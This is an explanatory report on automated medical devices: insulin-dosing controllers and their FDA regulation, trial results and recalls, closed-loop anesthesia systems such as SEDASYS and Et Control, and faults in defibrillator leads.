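Suppose a person's glucose is 200 mg/dL, the target is 110, and one unit of insulin lowers their glucose by 50. They need (200 − 110) ÷ 50 = 1.8 units. Five minutes after the pump delivers that dose, the sensor still reads about 200, because the insulin has barely begun to act. Software that used only the latest reading would give another 1.8 units every five minutes, and within an hour the person would have had more than 20 units. Automated insulin delivery (AID) software therefore estimates active insulin, the part of earlier doses that has yet to take effect, and subtracts it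 from each new dose. If the reading is still 200 and 1.0 unit is still active, the next dose is 1.8 − 1.0 = 0.8 units.

Tandem's Control-IQ forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead from sensor readings, past insulin delivery and the user's entries for meals, exercise and sleep, according to the FDA memorandum in Innolitics' *Control-IQ Technology* (2019). Every five minutes, the software can raise, lower or stop basal insulin to keep glucose between 112.5 and 160 mg/dL. The range is 112.5–120 during sleep and 140–160 during exercise. If the forecast goes above 180 despite the extra basal insulin, the software can add a correction bolus, a larger dose given all at once. It gives 60% of the calculated amount, at most once an hour.

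Those two limits cap the harm from a wrong forecast, and others apply when information is missing. According to Innolitics, Insulet's Omnipod 5, a tubeless pump that sticks to the skin, gives no more than the preprogrammed basal rate if it gets no sensor data for 20 minutes. Some people are too small for the limits to protect them. When FDA authorized Control-IQ, the label excluded anyone who weighed under 55 pounds or needed less than 10 units of insulin a day.

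### Two ways to steer glucose

A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller responds to the gap between the current reading and the target:

Insulin rate = a × gap + b × (sum of past gaps) + c × (speed at which glucose is rising) − d × (active insulin)

The first term responds to how high glucose is now. The second grows if glucose stays high for hours, which suggests that the person needs more insulin than usual. The third adds insulin early when glucose is rising quickly. The last term, insulin feedback, prevents the repeated dosing in the example above. The letters are constants that set the strength of each response. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G uses this kind of controller, according to *Closed-loop for type 1 diabetes*.

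A model-predictive controller contains a mathematical model of how glucose responds to insulin and food. At each reading it runs many possible series of doses through the model and picks the one with the lowest score:

Score = sum of (forecast glucose − target)² + w × sum of (change in dose)²

Because misses are squared, one miss of 60 mg/dL adds 3,600 to the score, while three misses of 20 add 1,200 in total. The constant w sets how strongly the controller avoids abrupt changes in dose. The controller chooses only from doses between zero and a fixed maximum, delivers only the first dose of the series with the lowest score, and repeats the calculation at the next reading. *Hybrid Closed Loop Overcomes the Impact of Missed or Suboptimal Meal Boluses*, an analysis of a French trial in children, describes Control-IQ as a controller of this type.

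The model-predictive approach can allow for a meal the user has just entered, before the food has raised glucose. But its forecast depends on a model that may not fit someone who is ill or has just exercised. A PID controller needs no forecast, but it responds mostly to glucose changes that have already happened.

### Why meals remain the user's job

Fast-acting insulin has its strongest effect an hour or more after the dose and keeps working for several hours, while a starchy meal can raise glucose within about 15 minutes. Software that detects a meal only from sensor readings starts dosing late. If it gives enough insulin to stop the rise quickly, much of that insulin is still working after the body has absorbed the food, and glucose falls too low.

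Raising the basal rate can't cover a meal quickly enough. Someone who needs 1 unit for every 10 grams of carbohydrate needs 6 units for a 60-gram meal. If their basal rate is 1 unit an hour, tripling it supplies only 2 extra units an hour, so the meal dose would take three hours to deliver. Most AID systems are therefore "hybrid" closed loops, in which the user enters the carbohydrate and confirms a dose before eating, and the software controls the rest of the insulin delivery. The French analysis concluded that a hybrid system makes up for missed or badly estimated meal doses better than an ordinary pump and sensor, so forgetting a dose is less serious than it used to be.

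Control-IQ also automates part of the user's work by entering the current sensor reading into the calculator that suggests a bolus, but the calculator ignores whether glucose is rising or falling. Tandem compared doses based on the automatic entry with doses the user had changed by hand. When glucose started above 250 mg/dL, prolonged low glucose followed 13% of the automatic doses and 9% of those changed by hand. Below 250 there was no significant difference. Tandem responded by adding an explanation to its training materials. *Real-World Use of Control-IQ Technology*, a later study that followed users for a year, found no extra risk from the automatic entry.

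### From one approved system to a class of controllers

The review *Diabetes Technology* describes two randomized closed-loop studies from 2008 to 2011 in which staff typed each sensor reading into the controller and each command into the pump. A 2012 trial with 38 patients automated these steps, but the patients stayed in a clinical setting and the controller was a laptop wired to the equipment.

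The MiniMed 670G was the first hybrid system on sale. FDA gave it priority review and approved it through the PMA route on September 28, 2016, for people aged 14 and over with type 1 diabetes. According to the FDA summary in Innolitics' *MiniMed 670G System* (2016), users had to prick a finger before changing their insulin in response to a sensor reading, but the software changed their basal insulin on the same readings every five minutes. This is probably because a basal adjustment is a fraction of a unit and the next reading can correct it, whereas a correction bolus may be several units at once. The 670G recommended a correction bolus when glucose was above 150 mg/dL, and the user decided whether to deliver it.

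Control-IQ gives correction boluses automatically, so it has more autonomy than the 670G, yet FDA put it in a lower risk class. Until then, the agency had approved dosing software only as part of a single, fixed system in class III, according to Healio's *FDA authorizes marketing of first interoperable insulin dosing controller* (2019). It now treated sensors, pumps and controllers as separate products that manufacturers could combine. FDA created a class for sensors in March 2018, one for pumps in February 2019, and one for controllers in December 2019, when Control-IQ became the first member through the De Novo route, according to MedTech Dive.

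The lower class does not mean that FDA thought a wrong dose less dangerous. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) puts harm from inappropriate drug delivery first in its list of risks. A new type of device starts in class III by law, whatever its risk, and moves to class II if FDA decides that a set of "special controls" is enough to make it reasonably safe and effective. The most important ones here require:

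- clinical data for every group of patients and every insulin named on the label, and data collected after launch if FDA considers it necessary
- a study showing that intended users can operate the device safely
- use only with sensors and pumps that meet the standards for their own classes, unless FDA accepts an alternative
- safe treatment when the connection to the sensor or pump drops, and when it returns
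- a log of commands, alarms and faults, and an agreed division of responsibility for investigating complaints

FDA also wanted improvements to reach patients sooner, and the 510(k) route makes that easier. Medtronic's dosing software joined the class on August 29, 2025, with Tandem's Control-IQ as the earlier device for comparison. The evidence listed in Innolitics' record is simulations and studies without a comparison group, including one of 222 people at home. Also on August 29, FDA approved a supplement to the 670G's PMA that covers the MiniMed 780G, a complete system that uses Medtronic's software and was first approved in 2023. Tandem's most recent clearance was in April 2026, for an updated version called Control-IQ+, according to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026).

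### What the pivotal studies found

The main measure in these studies is time in range, the share of the day when the sensor reads between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The 670G figures come from *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes*, and the others come from the FDA's Control-IQ memorandum. Each cell gives the value before the study and during or after it.

| Group | Time in range | Time below 70 mg/dL | HbA1c | Severe lows | DKA |
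|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 670G, 94 adults, 3 months | 68.8% → 73.8% | 6.4% → 3.4% | 7.3% → 6.8% | 0 | 0 |
| 670G, 30 adolescents, 3 months | 60.4% → 67.2% | 4.3% → 2.8% | 7.7% → 7.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Control-IQ, 112 people, 6 months | 61% → 71% | 3.6% → 1.6% | 7.40% → 7.06% | 0 | 1 |
| Comparison group, 56 people, 6 months | 59% → 59% | 2.8% → 2.3% | 7.40% → 7.39% | 0 | 0 |

The 670G study had no comparison group, although FDA's 2012 guidance recommended a randomized design, as Shankara, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Study Design and Data Analysis of Artificial Pancreas Device Systems*. Some of the change may therefore come from training and closer attention during the study. The Control-IQ trial, usually known as iDCL, had a comparison group that used a pump and sensor without automation (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019, *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop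 Control in Type 1 Diabetes*). That group's time below 70 mg/dL still fell by about 0.6 percentage points, almost a third of the fall with Control-IQ, but its time in range and HbA1c barely changed. Being in a study may thus explain part of the 670G's effect on low glucose, while its gain in time in range is more likely to come from the device.

The two iDCL groups differed by 12 percentage points of time in range, or almost three hours a day. The improvement was larger at night, when few people eat. At night, glucose was above 180 mg/dL 22.5% of the time with Control-IQ and 39.1% without it. By day, the figures were 28.6% and 38.3%. But *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy*, which pooled seven randomized trials in 2025, found similar gains by day and night. The estimated overall gain was 11.75 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.54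 to 13.97). The pooled trials showed no significant reduction in daytime low glucose.

Neither study provides much evidence about the most serious emergencies. The 670G study had no cases of DKA, but it covered only about 31 person-years, so the true rate could be as high as about 10 cases per 100 people a year. The one case of DKA in iDCL followed the failure of an infusion set, the tubing and small tube under the skin that carry the insulin.

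The second safety signal in iDCL was 13 episodes of high glucose or ketosis (raised ketones in the blood) with Control-IQ, compared with 2 in the comparison group, which was half the size. Many of these episodes counted only because the participant had contacted a clinician. Home meters, which measured ketones whether or not anyone called, recorded 14 high readings with Control-IQ and 15 without. That is about half as many per person with Control-IQ, so a difference in reporting seems the better explanation for the extra episodes. FDA still left the question open and ordered a study of at least 1,354 users for a year.

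*Real-World Use of Control-IQ Technology* found lower rates of severe low glucose and DKA than in historical data. The comparison is weak because the people in the older data may have had worse equipment and less support. The results suggest that a large increase in emergencies is unlikely, but they can't show how much of the decrease is due to the software.

### Type 2 diabetes and systems without meal entry

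People with type 2 diabetes usually still make some insulin but respond to it poorly, and those who inject it often need large doses. In a 13-week trial that Kudva and colleagues published in March 2025, 319 adults with insulin-treated type 2 diabetes used either Control-IQ+ or their usual insulin with a glucose sensor. Time in range rose from 48% to 64% with automation and from 51% to 52% without. HbA1c fell by 0.9 percentage points with automation and 0.3 without. One person, in the automated group, had severe low blood sugar. The trial suggests that automation also helps people with type 2 diabetes, though it was too short to measure rare harms.

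Meal entry may also be easier to remove in type 2 diabetes, since the body's own insulin helps limit the rise in glucose after eating. *Fully automated closed-loop insulin delivery in adults with type 2 diabetes* (2023) tested a system without meal entry in 26 adults, who used it for eight weeks and their usual treatment for another eight. Time in range was 66% with the closed loop and 32% with usual treatment. Nobody had severe low blood sugar in either period. One participant went to the hospital with an abscess where the tube entered the skin, and all six equipment faults in the trial occurred during the closed-loop period.

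Results in type 1 diabetes are more modest. *Lived Experience of Fully Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Adults* describes the CLEAR trial, which enrolled 26 adults whose HbA1c was at least 8% even with a pump. For eight weeks they used the CamAPS HX system with an especially fast insulin and did not enter meals. Their glucose was in range 50% of the time, compared with 36% when they used their own pump and a sensor. That is a real improvement for people who struggle with meal doses, but it is far below the 71% that hybrid users reached in iDCL, although those users started from better control.

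Users of Beta Bionics' iLet, which FDA cleared in 2023, announce a meal and whether it is larger or smaller than usual, but don't count carbohydrates. In the device's 13-week randomized trial, HbA1c fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the iLet and stayed at 7.7% with standard care. Severe lows were more frequent with the iLet (17.7 versus 10.8 per 100 person-years), but chance could easily explain the difference.

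*Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, a 2026 review of randomized trials, found no increase in low glucose among children using automated insulin delivery. In one of the trials, there were four severe lows with automation and three without it over six months. Among very young children, however, 60% of those on a closed loop had an adverse event, compared with 32% of those on standard care.

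### When the sensor, the software or the pump is wrong

Trials are too small to show how AID systems fail in everyday use, so most of the evidence on errors comes from recalls. The table sorts the main faults by the part that failed.

| Part | Fault | Effect on insulin | Reported harm | Possible with manual dosing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Abbott FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors read too low | Too little | 860 serious injuries, 7 deaths | Yes |
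| Software | Two faults in Control-IQ during iDCL | Too much or too little | 1 case of ketosis | No |
| Software | Control-IQ+ 7.9 misjudged gaps in sensor data | Too much or too little | None listed | No |
| Delivery | Tear inside Omnipod 5 pods | Too little | 476 serious injuries | Yes |
| Delivery | Tear in the tube outside the pod, three Omnipod models | Too little | 24 serious injuries | Yes |

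The Abbott sensor counts, as of January 7, 2026, come from FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. FDA describes the danger as coming from people's own decisions, such as eating too much carbohydrate or skipping insulin because the reading looks low. It gives separate instructions for finding the serial number to wearers who linked their sensor to an insulin delivery device, so some wearers had done this. But it does not say how many of the injured or dead were using automated insulin delivery, so nobody can tell from these figures how many of the harms followed an automated decision.

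An automated insulin delivery (AID) system would respond to a false low by automatically cutting insulin. Its controller can only steer the sensor reading toward the target, not the glucose in the blood. If a sensor consistently reads 60 mg/dL too low and the target is 110, the system tends to settle true glucose near 170. A sensor that read 60 too high would be far more dangerous, because the controller would push true glucose toward 50. In both cases the alarm depends on the same wrong reading. A user whose symptoms don't match the display can catch the error with a finger-prick test, but an AID user has less reason to look at the display.

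Both software faults temporarily halted the iDCL trial. One made the pump stop basal insulin and give correction boluses when it shouldn't have, and several people received excess insulin, though nobody was hurt. In the other, unfinished bolus requests wrongly paused insulin for about 45 participants, one of whom developed ketosis. Tandem fixed both with software updates during the trial.

The fault in version 7.9 of Tandem's pump software appeared in February 2025. When a sensor loses its connection, Control-IQ+ estimates the trend across the gap from the readings on either side. According to FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025), this estimate was wrong if either reading was above 255 mg/dL. FDA gives the cause only as a software design change, but 255 is also the largest number a single byte can hold, so one plausible explanation is that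 higher values wrapped around to near zero, turning a reading of 260 into 4. If glucose had really fallen from 260 to 200 during a 30-minute gap, the software would calculate a steep rise from 4 to 200 and might add insulin when glucose was already falling. If the high reading came at the end of the gap, the software would calculate a steep fall and cut insulin from someone who needed more. This would explain why FDA warned of errors in both directions.

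Tandem telephoned the affected customers and told them to turn off Control-IQ+, after which the pump would deliver its programmed basal rates. The recall covered 63 t:slim X2 pumps and, according to RegDataLab (2025), 85 Mobi pumps. Even if no injuries were reported, 148 pumps in use would be too few to tell much about how dangerous the fault was. A second recall followed in August 2025 because slightly later versions paired with a Dexcom G7 sensor could give an unexpected automatic correction bolus (ItsRecalled, *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. recalls t:slim X2 insulin pump with Interoperable Technology*, 2025). FDA placed it in class II, although the pump could give unrequested insulin.

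The two Omnipod recalls of 2026 had separate causes. In March, Insulet found that some Omnipod 5 pods had a small tear in the internal tubing, which let insulin leak inside the pod. Fierce Biotech's *Insulet recalls certain Omnipod 5 pumps over insulin leak risks* reported 18 serious cases. By April 17 the count was 476, according to FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* (2026). Insulet had added more lots by then, and publicity probably prompted many people to report earlier problems. The second recall, in May, concerned a tear in the cannula, the thin tube that enters the skin. It covered about 7 million pods, or 8.5% of Insulet's 2025 production. It also included the Omnipod DASH and Eros, which have no automated dosing, so the leak can harm people even when no algorithm controls the dose.

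When such a leak raises glucose, the software raises the dose, which may partly make up for a small tear. If glucose stays high and the software reaches its limit on automated delivery, the Omnipod 5 gives an alert, according to FDA records reproduced by ItsRecalled. The alert doesn't detect the leak itself, and FDA warns that some leaks cause no alert at all. The software also counts leaked insulin as active, because it tracks only what the pump pushed out. It may therefore hold back insulin that the person needs. Someone dosing by hand could make the same error if they trusted their pump's estimate of active insulin.

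The largest numbers of reported injuries thus come from sensors and pods, which manual users also depend on, but far more people were exposed to those faults than to the one in Control-IQ+ 7.9. In the pediatric trials in the 2026 review, investigators likewise attributed DKA to failed infusion sets or to people not using the device as instructed, and not to the algorithm. Such attributions can miss an indirect contribution from the algorithm. If it keeps glucose near normal for a while by pushing more insulin through a failing set, the user may find the problem later than with an ordinary pump.

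## Closed-loop anesthesia, with the clinician still in the room

An operating room always has someone watching the patient who can turn a drug up or down within seconds. The case for closed-loop anesthesia is therefore weaker than the case for an implanted defibrillator, which can act before help arrives. Closed-loop anesthesia offers steadier dosing and less routine work. FDA approved an implanted defibrillator in 1985 but did not approve software that adjusts an anesthetic gas until 2022.

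### Three systems that people confuse

Target-controlled infusion takes no reading from the patient. The clinician enters a target blood concentration for propofol, the most common intravenous anesthetic, and the pump uses a mathematical model to work out the dose:

First dose = target × V

Infusion rate after t minutes = target × V × (k₁₀ + k₁₂e^(−k₂₁t) + k₁₃e^(−k₃₁t))

V is the volume in which the drug mixes at once, and k₁₀ is the rate at which the body clears it. The other two terms describe drug passing into muscle and fat, which take up less as they fill. For a 70-kilogram patient and a target of 4 micrograms per milliliter, a pump running the widely used Marsh model gives 64 mg at once, then about 17 mg a minute, falling to 10 mg a minute after an hour. The true concentration often differs from the model's estimate by 20% to 30%, and only the clinician can notice the difference. Such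 pumps went on sale in Europe in 1996. By 2016 more than 90 countries had approved them, but the United States had not.

End-tidal control uses feedback from a sensor that measures the anesthetic in the last part of each breath out, which comes from deep in the lungs and therefore follows the concentration in the blood. In GE's version, Et Control, the clinician sets targets for oxygen and anesthetic. The software reaches them through what FDA's approval statement calls "multiple, limited adjustments" to the mix and flow of fresh gas, without measuring whether the patient is unconscious. Fischer (2022), in *GE Healthcare nabs FDA approval for anesthesia delivery software*, reports that it can hold the targets even when the patient's circulation and metabolism change during surgery.

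Closed-loop intravenous anesthesia systems monitor the patient's brain activity. Most tested systems use an EEG score called the bispectral index (BIS) and try to keep it between 40 and 60. Propofol takes a few minutes to have its full effect, and the monitor takes some seconds to update the score, so a controller that reacts too strongly will swing the patient between anesthesia that is too light and too deep.

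A rising index may also mean that the patient needs pain relief, not more propofol. Liu and colleagues (2011) tested a French system that responds to a small rise by adjusting only remifentanil, a short-acting opioid, and to a larger rise by adjusting propofol as well.

| System | Reading from the patient | What the clinician sets | What the system changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target-controlled infusion | None | Drug concentration in the blood | Infusion rate |
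| End-tidal control | Gas breathed out | Gas concentration | Mix and flow of fresh gas |
| Closed-loop intravenous anesthesia | EEG index | Index value | Infusion rate |

### What the trials found

In randomized trials, closed-loop intravenous systems have kept the index on target for longer than clinicians did by hand.

| Trial | Patients | Target | Time on target, closed loop | Time on target, manual |
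|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2006 | 164 | 40 to 60 | 89% | 70% |
| Liu and colleagues, 2011 | 167 | 40 to 60 | 82% | 71% |
| Puri and colleagues, 2016 | 242 | Within 10 points of the chosen value | 81% | 55% |

Two meta-analyses from 2017 found that closed loops increased time on target. Pasin and colleagues pooled 12 trials with 1,284 patients and found about 15 percentage points more time at the target depth. Brogi and colleagues pooled 36 trials of closed loops for several purposes and found a gain of about 17 points.

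These comparisons favor the controller because they measure performance with the same index the controller uses to adjust the dose. If the index is wrong for a particular patient, a good controller will steadily hold that patient at the wrong depth of anesthesia.

The benefits a patient might notice are smaller. Pasin and colleagues found that patients recovered about two minutes sooner with a closed loop and needed 0.37 mg/kg less propofol to fall asleep, where the usual dose is roughly 2 mg/kg.

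The evidence on thinking and memory after surgery is mixed. Joosten and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 90 older patients to manual care or to three closed loops, which controlled the anesthetic drugs, fluids and ventilation. A week later, the closed-loop group scored one point higher on a 30-point cognitive test. Because all three loops ran together, the trial can't show which one helped, and a one-point difference among 90 people is weak evidence. Mahr and colleagues (2021) tested only the anesthetic loop in older patients and found no reduction in cognitive disorders after surgery.

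The much larger Balanced trial (2019) suggests why better control of the index may matter little. It assigned 6,644 older patients to a BIS target of 50 or 35. After a year, 6.5% of the patients assigned to 50 and 7.2% of those assigned to 35 had died, a difference that could be due to chance. If aiming 15 points lower has no clear effect on survival, holding the index a few points closer to its target is unlikely to have one.

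Most of the evidence on end-tidal control is about saving gas. *End-tidal Control software for use with Aisys closed circuit anaesthesia systems* (2014), a briefing from NICE, the body that advises the English health service, found five studies comparing the software with manual control, of which only one, with 200 patients, was randomized. GE HealthCare's *Aisys CS2 Anesthesia Delivery System with Et Control Software Literature Summary* describes a 2025 review in which the software reduced anesthetic use in eight of ten studies. The average saving was 32.2% for desflurane and 30.1% for isoflurane, but only 4.1% for sevoflurane. Desflurane has the strongest warming effect of the anesthetics, and the European Union has restricted its use since January 2026, so hospitals there can expect smaller savings than these figures suggest.

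### SEDASYS

Ethicon Endo-Surgery, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, designed SEDASYS to sedate people with propofol without an anesthesia professional. It was meant for colonoscopy and for EGD, an examination of the esophagus and stomach through a flexible tube. Propofol's label limits its administration to people trained in general anesthesia. Without such a person, a gastroenterologist and a nurse usually sedate patients with midazolam (a sedative) and an opioid, which wear off more slowly than propofol.

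The system automated only part of the job. According to FDA's summary of the evidence, the team entered a dose rate, and the device gave a loading dose over three minutes before continuing at that rate. It then monitored the patient's breathing, oxygen, heart and blood pressure. It also prompted the patient, by sound and vibration, to press a button on a handset, and the response limited how far the team could raise the dose. The device acted alone in these situations:

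- If the patient's blood oxygen fell to 92%, or breathing slowed, it paused propofol and later resumed at a lower rate.
- If breathing stopped for too long or oxygen fell further, it stopped propofol until a clinician restarted it.
- As oxygen fell, it raised the flow of supplemental oxygen from 2 liters a minute to 8 and then 12.

SEDASYS never raised the propofol rate above what the team had entered, so its own decisions erred toward too little drug, like those of a pump that can only suspend insulin. It left the clinician to manage low blood pressure, because the cause might be a reflex that cutting the dose would not fix. It also couldn't open a blocked airway or breathe for the patient.

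The team could also override SEDASYS by pressing a button to give an extra dose. The button worked even when the patient had low oxygen or had stopped breathing, although the device displayed a warning. In the main trial, staff used the button in 77% of colonoscopies with SEDASYS.

In 2007, that trial randomly assigned 1,000 patients to SEDASYS or to the usual sedation, with no anesthesiologist required. Its main measure combined the depth and length of each fall in oxygen saturation below 90%. A patient who spent 20 seconds at 85% would score 100.

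| Result | SEDASYS | Usual sedation |
|---|---|---|
| Average low-oxygen score, colonoscopy | 17.8 | 98.8 |
| Had an episode of low oxygen, colonoscopy | 5% | 15% |
| Stopped breathing for over 30 seconds, colonoscopy | 35% | 33% |
| Average recovery time, colonoscopy | 2.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Deeper sedation than intended, all patients | 2.4% | 1.0% |

The extra oxygen probably explains much of the better oxygen score, because pauses in breathing were about as common in both groups. The two groups also received different drugs, so the trial shows that propofol, oxygen and monitoring worked well together, but not how much the automation contributed. The improvement in the oxygen score was not statistically significant in EGD patients. Twelve patients with SEDASYS and five without were sedated more deeply than intended, a difference that chance could explain.

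### Refusal, approval and withdrawal

In May 2009 an FDA advisory panel voted 8 to 2 to approve SEDASYS with conditions, but the agency rejected it in 2010. The FDA objected that the episodes of deep sedation did not support letting more kinds of staff give propofol. It also found the proposed training in deep sedation management and airway skills inadequate, partly because no study had tested whether it worked. Europe and Canada approved the device in May 2010.

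Ethicon then appealed the refusal through a process that Medtech Insight's *Ethicon Gains PMA For SEDASYS; Opens New Opportunity In GI Medicine* describes as rarely used. FDA approved SEDASYS in May 2013, more than five years after receiving the application. The approval covered only adults who were healthy or had mild disease. It required special training and a team member whose only task was sedation. It also required an anesthesia professional on site who could respond in an emergency, which undercut the purpose of the device.

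FDA offered Ethicon a way to remove the restriction through two studies. In one, Ethicon had to record how staff responded to alarms in 866 patients, and a single confirmed failure to respond would keep the restriction in place. In the other, it had to follow 7,430 patients and count how often an anesthesia professional had to rescue one, and two rescues would also keep the restriction in place. FDA did not approve a protocol for post-approval research until October 2014, according to a copy of its records on beudamed. FDA's list of required studies now shows both as "Terminated".

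Johnson & Johnson had estimated, in *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) for the SEDASYS System*, that 15 million US patients were candidates for the procedures. It began a limited launch in 2014 and stopped selling the device in March 2016. People have explained the failure in several ways:

- Anesthesiologists, whose professional society had opposed approval, discouraged hospitals from buying it.
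- Hospitals still needed an anesthesia professional on site, which removed much of the saving.
- Many US doctors and patients preferred deep sedation, which the device was not allowed to provide.
- Insurers often paid for an anesthesiologist separately, so the clinic had little reason to economize. From 2015 Medicare also stopped charging patients a share of that cost for screening colonoscopies.
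- Johnson & Johnson was cutting costs throughout its device business, and a slow seller was an easy target.

Software trouble may have added to the cost. FDA approved corrections to the bedside monitor's software in March 2016, the month sales ended, according to beudamed. The commercial explanations are compatible, but none is decisive. None implies that the device was unsafe, but because the two studies ended, nobody found out how safe it was without an anesthesia professional nearby.

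### An easier approval for a more active loop

Et Control has more freedom than SEDASYS had, because it can raise the anesthetic as well as lower it. Yet its US review was much quicker. FDA filed GE's application in May 2021 and approved it on March 17, 2022, and its summary lists no advisory panel (FDA, 2022). GE Healthcare (2022) called it the first software of its kind to win US approval. The company had sold it in Europe since 2010, and anesthesia providers in more than 100 countries were using it by the time FDA approved it. Most of the US delay therefore came before the review that led to approval.

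FDA seems to have treated the two devices differently because of who uses them. Et Control is used by an anesthesia clinician who could do the same job by hand and can rescue the patient. SEDASYS was meant for staff without the training in general anesthesia that propofol's label calls for, so FDA was judging a change in staffing as well as a machine.

### Why defibrillators had an easier path

Routine sedation is already very safe, unlike untreated VF, which is nearly always fatal, so a new sedation system can show only a small benefit and might add a rare disaster. No SEDASYS patient died or went to the hospital in the trial, but with 496 patients the true rate of such events could still have been about 6 in 1,000. That rate would be unacceptable for healthy people having a colonoscopy. Ruling out rare deaths would require a trial of many thousands of patients.

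The signal is also less direct. A defibrillator detects VF from the heart itself, but the EEG index is an indirect measure of consciousness. Schuller and colleagues (2015) gave muscle relaxants, but no anesthetic, to ten awake volunteers, and the index fell as low as 44. A closed loop would treat that value as adequate anesthesia and give too little drug. The anesthetic ketamine can raise the index while deepening anesthesia, so a loop might give too much.

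Propofol also affects breathing and blood pressure, which adds to the difficulty. A shock has side effects too, but it is over in an instant, and the device can check the rhythm afterward. An anesthetic loop has to manage side effects for hours or leave them to someone else.

These arguments justify caution about removing the clinician, but they are much weaker reasons to stop a clinician from using a closed loop while supervising it. FDA's approval of Et Control suggests that the agency came to agree.

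### The 2015 workshop and the 2023 guidance

FDA held a workshop on closed loops in critical care in October 2015, which its staff later summarized in *Regulatory Considerations for Physiological Closed-Loop Controlled Medical Devices* (Parvinian, Scully and colleagues, 2018). Experts told the agency it needed reviewers who thoroughly understood algorithms, according to The Gray Sheet's *To Best Oversee Physiological Closed-Loop Devices, FDA Needs Regulators Who ‘Get’ Algorithms*. Reduced workload was a central attraction of these devices, but *A Lumped-Parameter Model of the Cardiovascular System Response* notes a concern that they give caregivers a false sense of security.

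The FDA guidance that followed in 2023 deals mainly with the moments when control passes between the machine and a person. Entrance criteria specify what information the system must have about the patient before automatic control begins, and exit criteria specify what it must report to the user when automatic control ends. During automatic control, the device should detect faults and switch to a fallback mode that doesn't get in the way of a person taking over.

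If an EEG electrode comes loose during an operation, the device needs a fallback. FDA's example is a pump that continues at a preset rate, alerts the clinician and displays the reason, the recent vital signs and the amount of drug given so far. If the controller had settled on 60 micrograms per kilogram a minute for a frail patient and the preset rate is 100, the patient gets two-thirds more drug until someone responds. FDA therefore wants manufacturers to consider how long users take to react. If the user resumes automatic control, the device should prompt them to enter any drugs they gave in the meantime, so that its dose limits still hold.

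A loop can also hide a problem by correcting for it. If a patient is bleeding slowly and the software raises the dose of a blood-pressure drug to compensate, the pressure stays normal and the usual alarm doesn't sound. A clinician adjusting the drug by hand would notice needing more and more of it. The guidance recommends that manufacturers display the current and past doses and have the device warn when it nears its limits.

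The guidance names four ways in which automation can weaken the clinician's supervision:

- Automation bias is believing the machine's information without checking it.
- Complacency is monitoring less often or less carefully because the machine seems reliable.
- Loss of situational awareness is losing track of the state of the patient or device because the machine is making the decisions.
- Skill degradation is forgetting how to make those decisions through lack of practice.

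Manufacturers can't rely on an instruction to "watch the patient." If the label expects users to recognize danger and step in, the FDA wants human-factors tests showing that they can. It also suggests letting trainees experience complacency, missed alarms and automation failures in simulation. Some errors appear only in real use, so the FDA's guidance asks companies to record how users respond to faults during clinical studies. The alarm study required for SEDASYS would have provided this kind of evidence.

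The guidance is less specific about clinical trials. Lenz (2022), in *Keeping the Patient in the Loop*, was struck that clinical testing did not seem to be a major focus of the 2021 draft, and the final version makes no specific recommendations for designing clinical studies. Al-Faruque (2023), in *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback*, reports that FDA added sensors that drift out of calibration to its list of risks at GE's request, and sensor failure at Medtronic's.

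In August 2026 FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to a law firm's analysis, Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper ranks risk by how much the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by the harm a wrong output could cause. FDA asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for close monitoring afterward, and whether software agents that carry out several steps alone need extra oversight. It took comments on the paper until October 19. It also scheduled a workshop for December 2 and 3 on robotic devices that act autonomously or under remote control, according to its *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026). Neither the paper, which is not draft guidance, nor the workshop changes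 the rules for anesthesia loops, which generally use conventional control algorithms. If FDA did move more of the evidence to the period after approval, a device like SEDASYS might reach patients sooner, but its two post-approval studies show that such evidence may never be collected if the product fails commercially.

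## Hardware faults: broken leads and external defibrillators that fail

A defibrillator may break down unnoticed inside a patient's chest or in a wall cabinet, whereas an anesthesia machine breaks down in front of a clinician. A broken lead can make an ICD act when it shouldn't or stop it from acting when it should. An AED does nothing until someone opens it, so a fault nearly always means that it fails to deliver a needed shock.

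### How a broken wire imitates VF

The lead of a transvenous ICD is a cable two to three millimeters thick that holds several conductors. Some run to small electrodes near the tip, which pick up the heart's signal and deliver pacing. Others carry the shock to larger coils. The lead flexes with every heartbeat, about 100,000 times a day.

If a sensing conductor cracks, its broken ends keep touching and parting as the heart beats or the patient moves. Each contact makes a brief voltage spike, which the ICD counts as a beat. *Transvenous Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillator (ICD) Lead Performance* (Providência, Kramer and colleagues, 2015) pooled studies, several of which looked for intervals under 220 milliseconds, or more than 270 beats a minute, as a sign of this noise. Rates that high fall in the VF zone, where ICDs typically apply no further tests, so the ICD shocks a person whose heart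 is beating normally.

Noise can also stop an ICD from pacing a slow heart, because the device withholds pacing whenever it senses a beat and can mistake noise for one. *Managing patients with advisory defibrillator leads* (Bracke and van Gelder, 2015) cites a group of 848 patients with one faulty type of lead, of whom 13 had a failure to pace. One of them fainted and none died.

A break in a high-voltage conductor causes no such warning noise. The ICD recognizes VF and charges, but the current can't reach the heart.

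### Sprint Fidelis

Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis lead was 2.2 millimeters thick, half a millimeter thinner than the company's Sprint Quattro. Doctors expected thin leads to be easier to implant and less likely to cause clots in the vein. By October 4, 2007, they had implanted about 268,000 Fidelis leads worldwide, 172,000 of them in the United States, according to the FDA.

Eleven days later, Medtronic suspended sales. Medtronic's *Urgent Medical Device Information* (2007), a letter to doctors, reported 665 confirmed fractures in returned leads. About 90% were in the sensing and pacing conductors, and the rest were in the high-voltage conductors. Medtronic had also identified five deaths in which a fracture was a possible or likely contributing factor.

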